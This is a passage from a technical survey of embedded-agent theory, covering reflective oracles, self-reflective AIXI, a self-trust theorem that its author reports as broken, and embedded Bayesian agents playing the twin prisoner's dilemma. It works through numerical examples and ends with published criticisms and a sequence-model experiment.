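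Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the bad action sequences. Doing so would be odd in the copying environment, where always taking action 1 earns the full reward and produces a computable history. A bad sequence can't be computable, so it must contain action 0 infinitely often, and the agent gives up a reward each time. But in other environments, the percept might copy the action while the reward depends on something else, and then the agent would have no such reason to avoid the bad sequences.

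### A device for predicting oneself

Joint AIXI's actions would remain outside its hypotheses even on a more powerful computer. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains the problem for a predictor whose hypotheses are programs. Some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, so the predictor needs a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that identifies which programs will finish. But this oracle only works for programs that don't use it, so the predictor isn't one of its own hypotheses. If the hypotheses can use the oracle too, the predictor needs a stronger one. Kusum notes that the same problem arises with every deterministic oracle.

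A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with a probability above a threshold $p$. For a program that always finishes, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above a threshold of 1/2, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. If $r$ is the probability of a yes, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. The only consistent value is $r=1/2$, which puts the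 program exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

This example needs only one consistent answer, but a reflective oracle must give consistent answers for every program at once. The original proof that such oracles exist uses a fixed-point argument, which doesn't give a way to find a consistent set of answers.

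A program can use the oracle to estimate any of these probabilities, including its own. It starts with a threshold of 1/2, then tries 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval this way. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024. The program never has to run the program whose probability it is estimating, so two agents can predict each other without an endless regress of simulations.

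The oracle also reassigns the probability that a program runs forever to the outputs 0 and 1. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats it as outputting 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 the rest of the time. Different reflective oracles may fix different numbers, so the theory describes a family of possible agents.

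### How an agent can be among its own hypotheses

An agent can belong to its own class only if a program with the oracle can compute both its mixture and its choice. Wyeth and colleagues compute the mixture with a program that contains its own description and uses the oracle to find the probability that the program itself has already given to the history so far. This probability is the denominator that caused trouble for the ordinary mixture. The resulting predictor is a member of the class, and it gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it.

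Choosing an action raises a further problem, because a program that approximates two values can't always tell a tie from a tiny difference. The solution is to let the oracle compare them. With values $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ between 0 and 1, the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+V(A)-V(B)\big)$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is equally good. The agent's choice is therefore the output of a program with the oracle, and such programs are among its hypotheses.

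Fallenstein and colleagues used this approach to define a reflective version of AIXI. It also helps with a problem in game theory that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. They proved that if each player's beliefs in a repeated game contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies, the players come to act roughly as in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who believe the others' strategies come from that class. For two decades researchers knew only small classes like this, and several theorems seemed to rule out larger ones.

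One of these impossibility theorems assumes that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always picks an action the random strategy might have picked. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle for what the $t$-th program in a list would do and does the opposite. The list includes every deterministic program, so this strategy acts differently from each of them at some step.

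In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extended the work. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate equilibrium even if they don't know the game at first. They also found a reflective oracle that is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program's guesses at its answers eventually settle on the right ones, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and they provide one. Their class contains all computable strategies and its own best responses, and suitable oracles make the whole construction limit-computable.

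For several players, the construction assumes that they all use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. A single agent that predicts itself doesn't need this assumption, because it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The agent still has unlimited time to compute, so the theory doesn't explain how a real machine with limited resources should reason about itself.

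### Learning percepts whatever the actions

A reflective predictor can learn the copying rule even when the other symbols are arbitrary. Kusum proves this for any computable rule that fixes some symbols in a sequence and leaves the rest open. For the copying environment, the proof compares the predictor $\rho$ with a hypothesis $\kappa$ that uses the exact rule for each percept and takes its action probabilities from $\rho$. The reflective class contains such a hypothesis because programs with the oracle can compute $\rho$'s forecasts, but the ordinary class may not.

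Since $\kappa$ has some positive weight $w$, we have $\rho(h)\ge w\,\kappa(h)$ for every history $h$. Writing out both sides as products gives

$$\prod_k\rho(a_k\mid h_k)\,\rho(e_k\mid h_ka_k)\;\ge\;w\prod_k\rho(a_k\mid h_k)\times1,$$

where the last factor is the rule's probability for the correct percepts. The action probabilities are the same on both sides and cancel:

$$\prod_k\rho(e_k\mid h_ka_k)\ge w.$$

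AIXI had this same guarantee in the copying environment, and here it holds for a model that also predicts the actions. However badly the predictor forecasts the actions, its mistakes can't outweigh the evidence for the rule.

Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give probabilities, such as "the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.8", or only a range of probabilities. If the rule and some fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, the expected squared errors at the positions the rule covers add up to at most $\tfrac12\times100\times\ln2\approx35$. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked in 2011 whether the ordinary normalised predictor can learn random rules of this kind. Kusum answers this for the reflective predictor but not for the ordinary one.

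The paper is about inputs and labels, as when a classifier has to predict each label but not which inputs it will get. Kusum doesn't claim that the inputs can be read as actions and the labels as percepts, but the theorem seems to allow this because it places no condition on where the inputs come from. An agent with this predictor would then learn to predict the percepts of any computable environment, even if its actions were uncomputable or something interfered with them. However, it would learn only what follows the actions it takes, and the theorem doesn't ensure that it explores or chooses well.

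In an earlier, related post, *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior* (2025), Chiang and Wyeth showed that a reflective predictor can combine *sleeping experts*, which make predictions only at some steps. Each expert may use the entire history before it wakes. Chiang and Wyeth argued that the ordinary predictor has only a weak form of this ability.

### Planning one step ahead on a joint model

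Wyeth combined the joint reflective model with Self-AIXI's one-step planning and called the result *self-reflective AIXI*. It values actions by Self-AIXI's formula, but uses the single mixture $\rho$ to predict both percepts and its own later actions. Joint AIXI instead plans as if it will take the best action at every later step. Wyeth finds one-step planning more natural for an agent that treats its own future actions as uncertain.

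With reflective oracles, the choice between one mixture and two matters less than it may seem. Each design's hypotheses include the other's distribution over histories, so each assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that its actions and its environment have common causes, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they don't. The priors still differ, which can matter while the agent has little experience.

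The robot that cleans irradiated rooms shows why an agent might want to learn from its own mistakes. Half of the rooms are irradiated, and the robot can't sense the radiation. It misbehaves 70% of the time in an irradiated room and 5% of the time in a clean one. Radiation also destroys its camera 40% of the time. The robot enters a room and misbehaves once, and nothing it sees reveals whether there is radiation. On a joint model that includes these facts, the probability of radiation rises from 0.5 to

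$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.05}\approx0.93,$$

so the chance of losing the camera rises from 0.20 to 0.37. AIXI treats the bad action as an input and leaves the chance at 0.20. A Self-AIXI agent with independent priors would expect to misbehave again but would also leave the camera's chance at 0.20, at least until it had learned the connection from its percepts.

The joint model also lets the robot plan around small errors. Suppose it can reach a room by a detour, worth 0.8, or by a ledge, worth 1 if it takes ten correct steps and 0 if it makes a mistake. Radiation spoils 5% of its steps. AIXI values the ledge at 1, even if it has often fallen. Self-reflective AIXI can learn the error rate. It still assumes that it controls its present action, so it applies the error rate only to the nine later steps and values the ledge at $0.95^9\approx0.63$, slightly above the true value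 of $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$. Since this is below 0.8, it takes the detour.

Wyeth models *action corruption* as a function that maps the history and the agent's chosen action to the action carried out. If a program with the oracle can compute the corruption and the environment, the real process is among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent learns to predict the histories that occur. Wyeth also assumes that the corruption gives each action some fixed minimum chance of being carried out, so that the agent explores actions it might otherwise avoid and learns accurate values for all of them.

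The agent assigns every finite history a positive probability, so it can condition on any action, even if it has read its own source code and is almost certain what it will do. Wyeth leaves open how the agent behaves when some of these probabilities become extremely small.

### Trusting oneself to go on choosing well

When nothing corrupts its actions, self-reflective AIXI should ideally do as well as an agent that plans every step. Wyeth proposed a theorem about when it does. Let $\pi$ be the agent's own policy, $\mu$ the true environment, which is deterministic, and $P^\pi_\mu(h)$ the probability of history $h$ when the two interact. The agent has *self-trust* to degree $1-\delta$ if

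$$\rho(h)\ge(1-\delta)\,P^\pi_\mu(h)\quad\text{for every history }h.$$

By the theorem, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a small enough $\delta>0$ for which the agent's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The agent only has to expect, with high probability, that it will keep choosing by the same rule, and doesn't have to believe that it is optimal. In Wyeth's summary, an agent that is "locally optimizing" and expects to continue is nearly optimal overall.

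By a second part of the theorem, the agent stays nearly optimal if discounting is geometric and no actions tie. In a deterministic environment, the percepts never count against the trusted hypothesis, and the agent's own actions always fit it. Ties could weaken the agent's trust in that hypothesis, because the agent breaks them at random and might by chance take a series of actions that another hypothesis predicts better.

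Wyeth has since added a notice that the theorem is "currently broken". The proof replaces the agent's value estimates with the values of the best later actions, but those estimates can be too low after an action the agent wouldn't take.

This can happen in the example of the swimmer who might sink, where staying on the island is worth 0.5. The agent's actual policy is to stay, but to swim if it is ever in the water. The agent gives this policy probability 0.99 and gives the remaining 0.01 to a hypothesis under which it jumps half the time and then almost always sinks. To value jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. Its actual policy never jumps, so that policy's weight falls to zero, even though it correctly predicts what the agent would do in the water. Under the remaining hypothesis, the agent almost always drowns, so it values jumping at about 0 and stays, as it expected. Raising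 the probability of the actual policy to 0.9999 wouldn't change this. The example therefore looks like a counterexample to the theorem as well as to its proof.

The agent could still jump if the trusted hypothesis included a large enough chance of jumping by accident. With a 1% chance, the hypothesis would keep a weight of $0.0099/(0.0099+0.005)\approx0.66$ after a jump. Jumping would then be worth about 0.66, so the agent would jump. With a 0.1% chance, the weight would be only 0.17 and the agent would stay.

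Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair. Wyeth does not announce a repair in the title of any post listed up to mid-August 2026. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that Wyeth helped start in July 2026, listed among its open questions how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

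## The twin prisoner's dilemma and reasoning from one's own choice to another's

A robot with a joint model can learn about hidden radiation from its own mistakes. If another robot nearby runs the same program, it can also learn from its own choice what the other is choosing. Philosophers study this inference in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, which David Lewis discussed in 1979 as a form of Newcomb's problem. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff:

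| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

### One round against a copy

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability $q$, whichever choice that is. An agent that conditions on its action expects

$$\text{cooperate: }3q,\qquad\text{defect: }q+5(1-q)=5-4q,$$

so it cooperates when $q$ is above $5/7\approx0.71$. At $q=0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Against an exact copy, the values are 3 and 1.

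An agent that intervenes assigns the same probability $p$ to the other player cooperating, whichever option it is considering. Cooperating is then worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5p+(1-p)=1+4p$. Defecting is better by $1+p$, however similar the players are. Two copies that intervene therefore both defect and get 1 each, less than the 3 each they would get if they conditioned.

A high rate of matching choices is not enough to make a conditioning agent cooperate. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 95% of the time make the same choice in about 90% of games. But an agent in this game can't infer the other's choice from its own, so its expected payoff is 2.85 for cooperating and 4.8 for defecting. The agent should cooperate only if its own defection would be evidence that the other player defects too.

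### Hypotheses that include the agent

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues developed a general theory of agents that reason in this way. They call them *embedded Bayesian agents* because each one models itself as part of the world. An agent's hypotheses are *universes*, which give probabilities for both its actions and its percepts, and so describe the agent together with everything around it, including other agents. The agent predicts with a mixture $\rho$ of universes, as joint AIXI does, and updates their weights twice per step, first on its own action and then on the percept that follows.

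Meulemans and colleagues give a counterexample to splitting each universe into a policy and an environment and then averaging the environments, as AIXI does. It has two actions and two percepts, and works as a prisoner's dilemma if the percept is the other player's move. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.1 in the other. The two moves are independent within each universe, and the agent gives each universe a weight of 0.5.

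If the agent cooperates, its weight on the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other cooperates becomes $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. Cooperating is therefore worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72. After both have cooperated, the second update raises the weight on the first universe to about 0.99.

Splitting the universes leaves two environments, each with weight 0.5. The other player cooperates 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. The agent's move doesn't affect these weights, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting 3. The split has lost the information that cooperative agents tend to meet cooperative partners.

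One could avoid the loss by putting the figures 0.82 and 0.18 into a single environment in which the other player responds to the agent's move. An agent with only that hypothesis would choose the same actions as the embedded agent, but it would be certain of its environment, whereas the embedded agent is still unsure which universe it is in. This difference matters for agents that explore in proportion to their uncertainty, such as those that use Thompson sampling.

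### Best responses and shorter plans

To choose actions, the agent uses the percept probabilities $\rho(e\mid ha)$ from its mixture to find the policy with the highest expected reward, planning over all later steps. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy the *embedded best response*. The calculation does not use the self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$, because the policy being evaluated supplies the actions.

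A *one-step planner* maximizes only over its present action and lets the self-model supply the rest, an approach that Meulemans and colleagues take from Self-AIXI. A *k-step planner* maximizes over its next $k$ actions before it turns to the self-model:

$$Q^k(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\Big[r(e)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}(hae,a')\Big],$$

where $Q^1$ is the one-step planner's value. Once the self-model has learned to predict an agent that plans $k$ steps ahead, planning $k$ steps on top of its predictions amounts to planning $2k$ steps, and so on.

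All these agents condition on the next action, as SAEDT does. Meulemans and colleagues give a more basic reason not to treat the action as an intervention, besides the fit with predictive models and the chance to cooperate. Intervention suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. If the agent's deliberation is itself an event in the universe, nothing outside the universe sets the action, and modeling the action as if something did discards accurate evidence about similar agents.

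They set SPEDT aside because it is hard to formalize in their setting and less like current prediction models. They also set aside *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Applying that theory requires knowing what would happen if a fixed program gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and nobody has worked out the mathematics of such counterfactuals. The embedded agent avoids this problem because it is unsure which program it is.

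### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

Meulemans and colleagues assume a *grain of uncertainty*: the mixture gives positive probability to every history and every next action, so the agent can condition on any action. Including one universe that behaves at random is enough to satisfy this assumption.

The condition makes the values well defined but doesn't determine what they are. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.99 to both players cooperating. If the remaining 0.01 goes to both defecting, then defecting is worth 1 and the agent cooperates. If the 0.01 goes to the agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 5. If it goes to a universe where moves are random, defecting is worth 3 and cooperating 2.99. In all three cases the agent predicts almost the same thing, but it cooperates only in the first.

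The probability can also fall to zero in the limit, as the agent becomes certain what it will do. Meulemans and colleagues define the missing values as the limit of a series of models that each keep a little uncertainty. For the twins, they let the probability of joint defection shrink to zero. In every model of the series, defecting is evidence that the other twin defects, so cooperating remains the best response. A different series, in which only the agent might defect, would make defecting the best response.

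### Two rounds

Over several rounds, the agent can also learn how similar the other player is. Suppose it gives equal weight to two universes. In the "alike" universe, the players always make the same move, and they cooperate in 80% of rounds. In the "unrelated" universe, each player chooses its move by tossing its own fair coin every round.

If the agent cooperates in the first round, this alone raises its belief that they are alike from 50% to $0.4/0.65\approx62\%$, because alike players cooperate more often. Defecting lowers the belief to 29%. The other's move then changes it again:

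| First round | Belief that they are alike | Best second move | Value of second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 76% | cooperate | 2.75 |
| Both defect | 44% | defect | 2.52 |
| Moves differ | 0% | defect | 3.00 |

If there were only one round, the agent would defect by a tiny margin, since defecting is worth 2.43 and cooperating 2.42. With two rounds, it should cooperate first. The other cooperates with probability 0.81 if the agent does, so the plan is worth

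$$2.42+0.81\times2.75+0.19\times3\approx5.23.$$

Defecting first is worth 5.12. A one-step planner, which predicts its second move from its self-model, expects less from both openings (4.89 and 4.78) but also cooperates. An intervening agent defects in both rounds because the other player doesn't react to its actions in either universe.

### Learning that the other is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues work through a longer game between two agents that are identical but don't know it. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other having the same policy, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies. Under this prior, an agent's own move is not evidence that their policies are the same until the agent compares it with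 the other's move.

Let $m$ be the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would have made all the moves so far. After a history of matching moves, the agent believes that it faces a copy with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m},$$

and with these payoffs it cooperates when this is above one half.

Suppose that $\alpha=0.3$ and that each of the first few rounds rules out half of the remaining policies by weight. The agents start with a 30% belief in copying, so both defect. Joint defection is evidence that they think alike, so the belief rises to 46%. Both defect again, and it rises to 63%. This is high enough that both cooperate in the third round, and they keep cooperating because every further match strengthens the belief.

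This doesn't happen if $\alpha$ is too small. Some policies defect forever against a defector, so joint defection can never rule them out. If their total prior weight is $d$, the agents never start to cooperate unless $\alpha$ is above $d/(1+d)$. With $d=0.1$, the threshold is about 0.09.

An agent with AIXI's separate treatment of actions can also cooperate if its hypotheses include an environment that copies its move. With the same prior weights, its calculations are identical. It cooperates because it thinks its move *causes* the other player's, which is false in this game.

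### Equilibria between embedded agents

The general convergence theorem covers games that repeat forever, in which every player sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs. It assumes that each player always follows an embedded best response, that its mixture has a grain of uncertainty, and that the mixture has a grain of truth about the actual play, including the player's own behaviour. Then for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the players are in an *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium*. This means that:

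- each player's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and
- those beliefs predict the rest of the game to within $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities.

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different move assumes that the others' policies stay the same. Under that assumption, defecting is always better for the player in the one-round dilemma, so joint cooperation can't be an equilibrium. An embedded player may believe that the other player's move is correlated with its own, and then both joint cooperation and joint defection can be equilibria. The theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach. If the players' beliefs about themselves and about the others are independent, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's older result that play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

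A *correlated equilibrium*, in which players follow private signals from a common source, doesn't allow cooperation here either. The signals can coordinate the players' moves, but a player deciding whether to follow its signal still assumes that the others will follow theirs. The closest earlier idea is Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, in which each player maximizes expected utility conditional on its own act.

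In a subjective equilibrium, the players may disagree about what would follow from moves that nobody makes. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which all players evaluate such moves with the same probabilities. They prove that repeated play approaches an embedded equilibrium if all the players start with the same mixture. Kalai and Lehrer had shown that the subjective and shared versions of Nash equilibrium lead to the same behaviour in repeated games, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no shared one could.

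In the game between copies, the agents' hypotheses include the policy "defect for a while, then cooperate forever", so the grain of truth is easy to check. For a class that contains every computable universe, Meulemans and colleagues use either reflective oracles or their own *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture over programs that may consult the mixture itself. The inductor doesn't reassign the probability that a program runs forever, but it limits how often a program may consult it, so the agents can only approximate unlimited planning. All the agents must also share one prior, just as they would have to share a reflective oracle, and this in effect settles in advance that their predictions of each other will agree.

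### Do short programs favour twins?

The agent needs some reason to suspect that others are like it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that similarity is common, since several AI systems may come from one base model, and separate designers may arrive at the same solution to a problem. They also argue that a preference for short programs favours universes with two identical agents, because a program for such a universe has to describe the agent only once.

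Suppose an agent takes 100 bits to describe. A universe where it meets a different agent of the same length takes about 200 bits. If the instruction to reuse the first agent's program takes 10 bits, a universe where it meets a copy of itself takes 110 bits, so its weight is $2^{90}$ times greater.

This compares the copy with only one other partner, however. There may be close to $2^{100}$ partners of that length, and their combined weight can be about a thousand times that of the copy. The agent would then start with $\alpha\approx0.001$. If a stranger's moves match half the time, eleven matching rounds would still outweigh this low starting value. But "always defect" is also a short program. If it takes 5 bits, its weight is $1/32$, and $\alpha$ would have to be above 0.03 for the copies ever to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues say that description length supports a large $\alpha$, but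 in this example the preference for short programs keeps the copies defecting.

Their theorem on the subject is more modest. They measure the similarity between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by

$$\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

the number of bits that the prior saves by describing the two together. In the example with the 90% and 10% players, this is $\log_2(0.5/0.25)=1$ bit for each universe. They prove that a universal prior always links some policies to some environments in this way, whatever programming language defines the prior, and that there is no upper limit on the number of bits. So an agent with such a prior can't treat its own policy as wholly independent of its surroundings. The theorem doesn't imply that the prior gives much weight to any particular twin.

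### News and effects

A causal theorist will object that the agent cooperates only because cooperating is good news about the other player. The agent gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, and its move has no influence on the other's. In the example of the 90% and 10% players, defecting is worth 4.6 and cooperating 2.7 in the cooperative universe, while in the other universe defecting is worth 1.4 and cooperating 0.3. Defecting is better in every universe the agent thinks possible, and cooperating comes out ahead only because it shifts the agent's probabilities towards the better universe.

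The reply that nothing outside the universe sets the agent's action doesn't fully answer this. A causal theorist can agree that the action is an ordinary event and use it to predict what similar agents are doing. The dispute is over whether to choose an action for what it would cause or for what it would indicate. Intervention is one way to calculate what the action would cause, and it doesn't require anything to actually interfere with the action.

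Conditioning copies earn 3 each, while intervening copies earn 1 each. As in Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist can answer that the conditioning copies had better partners. Someone who intervened while facing a player sure to cooperate would earn 5. The comparison is more relevant to a designer who must choose one decision rule for many copies of a program, because the choice then affects both players. Even a causal theorist would want that designer to pick a rule that cooperates with copies.

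The evidence must also come from agents that decide in the same way. If the 90% and 10% figures come from players who followed habit, an agent that calculates its move and relies on those figures makes the same mistake as the imitator that opened a box and treated its own choice as a clue. The argument is safest for exact copies of a deterministic program given the same input, because their moves must match and the agent doesn't need statistics about other players.

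### Beliefs that nobody tests

As with Self-AIXI, the agent's predictions become accurate only for histories that occur, so its beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong forever. For example, an agent might believe that if it ever cooperated, all its later rewards would be zero. It would then always defect, so it would never learn that this belief is false.

In a repeated game with known payoffs, the agent can be wrong only about how the others would respond. When it must also learn its rewards and sees only part of what happens, the equilibrium concept rules out much less. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any such environment, *every* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, however badly the agents do. The same holds for subjective Nash equilibria, so embeddedness isn't the cause. But they suggest that embeddedness may make the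 problem worse, because an embedded agent can take deviating itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI's off-policy condition holds except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this for universal priors. For any fixed $k$, they construct a programming language and a computable environment in which an agent that plans $k$ steps ahead never learns to plan optimally. The agent can go "up" or "down", and its prior makes it nearly certain that it will go up, even after $k$ downs in a row. If a larger reward lies $k+1$ downs away, the agent's plan stops one step short, and its self-model predicts that it would turn back. This is the swimmer's problem over a longer distance, and it occurs even though the grain of truth holds.

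An agent that looks further ahead and more accurately as it gets older escapes this particular trap and no longer needs the off-policy condition. But it still only approaches the best response to its own beliefs. Thompson sampling could correct those beliefs by trying other policies at random, but random actions can do the agent lasting damage. Meulemans and colleagues leave safe exploration as an open problem.

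### Two published criticisms

In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, a paper for an AAAI symposium on machine consciousness, Bennett (2026) credits the framework with a unified account of agents that predict themselves and each other. He objects first to its prior, because the choice of programming language determines which universes count as short and therefore affects how the agents behave. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this. Their theorem that some link always exists holds for every language, but the size of $\alpha$, on which cooperation depends, varies with the language.

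Bennett instead favours the *weakest* rule that fits the data, the one compatible with the most possible continuations. In simulated tasks, the shortest rule differed from the weakest about 31% of the time. Choosing the shortest rule reduced the odds of generalizing by an average of 13 bits when all unseen constraints were equally likely, and by about 7 bits when they weren't. Choosing the weakest reduced them by 0 and 0.2 bits, respectively. The first comparison favours the weakest rule by design, since that rule is provably the best choice when all unseen constraints are equally likely. The simulations also use one shortest rule, whereas an embedded agent averages over many hypotheses.

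His second objection is that an agent needs more than self-prediction. It must also distinguish the events it caused from those it only observed, and it needs a way to bind its future self. The embedded agent's history does record actions and percepts separately, so the agent can distinguish what it caused from what it observed. But its update treats both as the same kind of evidence, which is also what the causal theorist objects to.

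Bennett simulated a game in which one player decides whether to trust another that could exploit it. No trust appeared when the second player stayed silent or made costless promises. When the second player could bind itself by paying to remove its option to exploit, trust appeared in 44% of cases over one round and 95% over five. The players have different roles and options, so one's choice isn't necessarily evidence about the other's. Embedded agents in that position would gain nothing from reasoning about similarity and might also need a contract.

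### Sequence models that play the dilemma

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an agent that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma and resembles a one-step planner on a joint model. A single sequence model predicts the agent's actions, observations and rewards. The researchers first train the model on 200,000 games of 100 rounds each, played between pairs of players with random strategies. In each later phase, they collect 20,000 new games and train the model on all the games so far.

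To choose a move, the agent uses the model to simulate possible futures for 15 rounds and estimates the value of each action from the results. Keeping the old games makes training more stable, which matters because the model's predictions influence the agent's moves, and those moves become the data that the model must predict next.

The random players in the first games presumably had unrelated strategies. If so, the model would begin with no reason to treat its own move as evidence of the other player's simultaneous move. It would have to learn any such link from later games between similar agents.

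A repeated game is also a poor test for such a link, because cooperation can have an ordinary causal benefit there. The other player sees the move and may cooperate in return within the next 15 rounds. A clearer test would use a single round, or agents that value only the current round, as in the game between copies, because those agents couldn't be cooperating to influence the other player's later moves.
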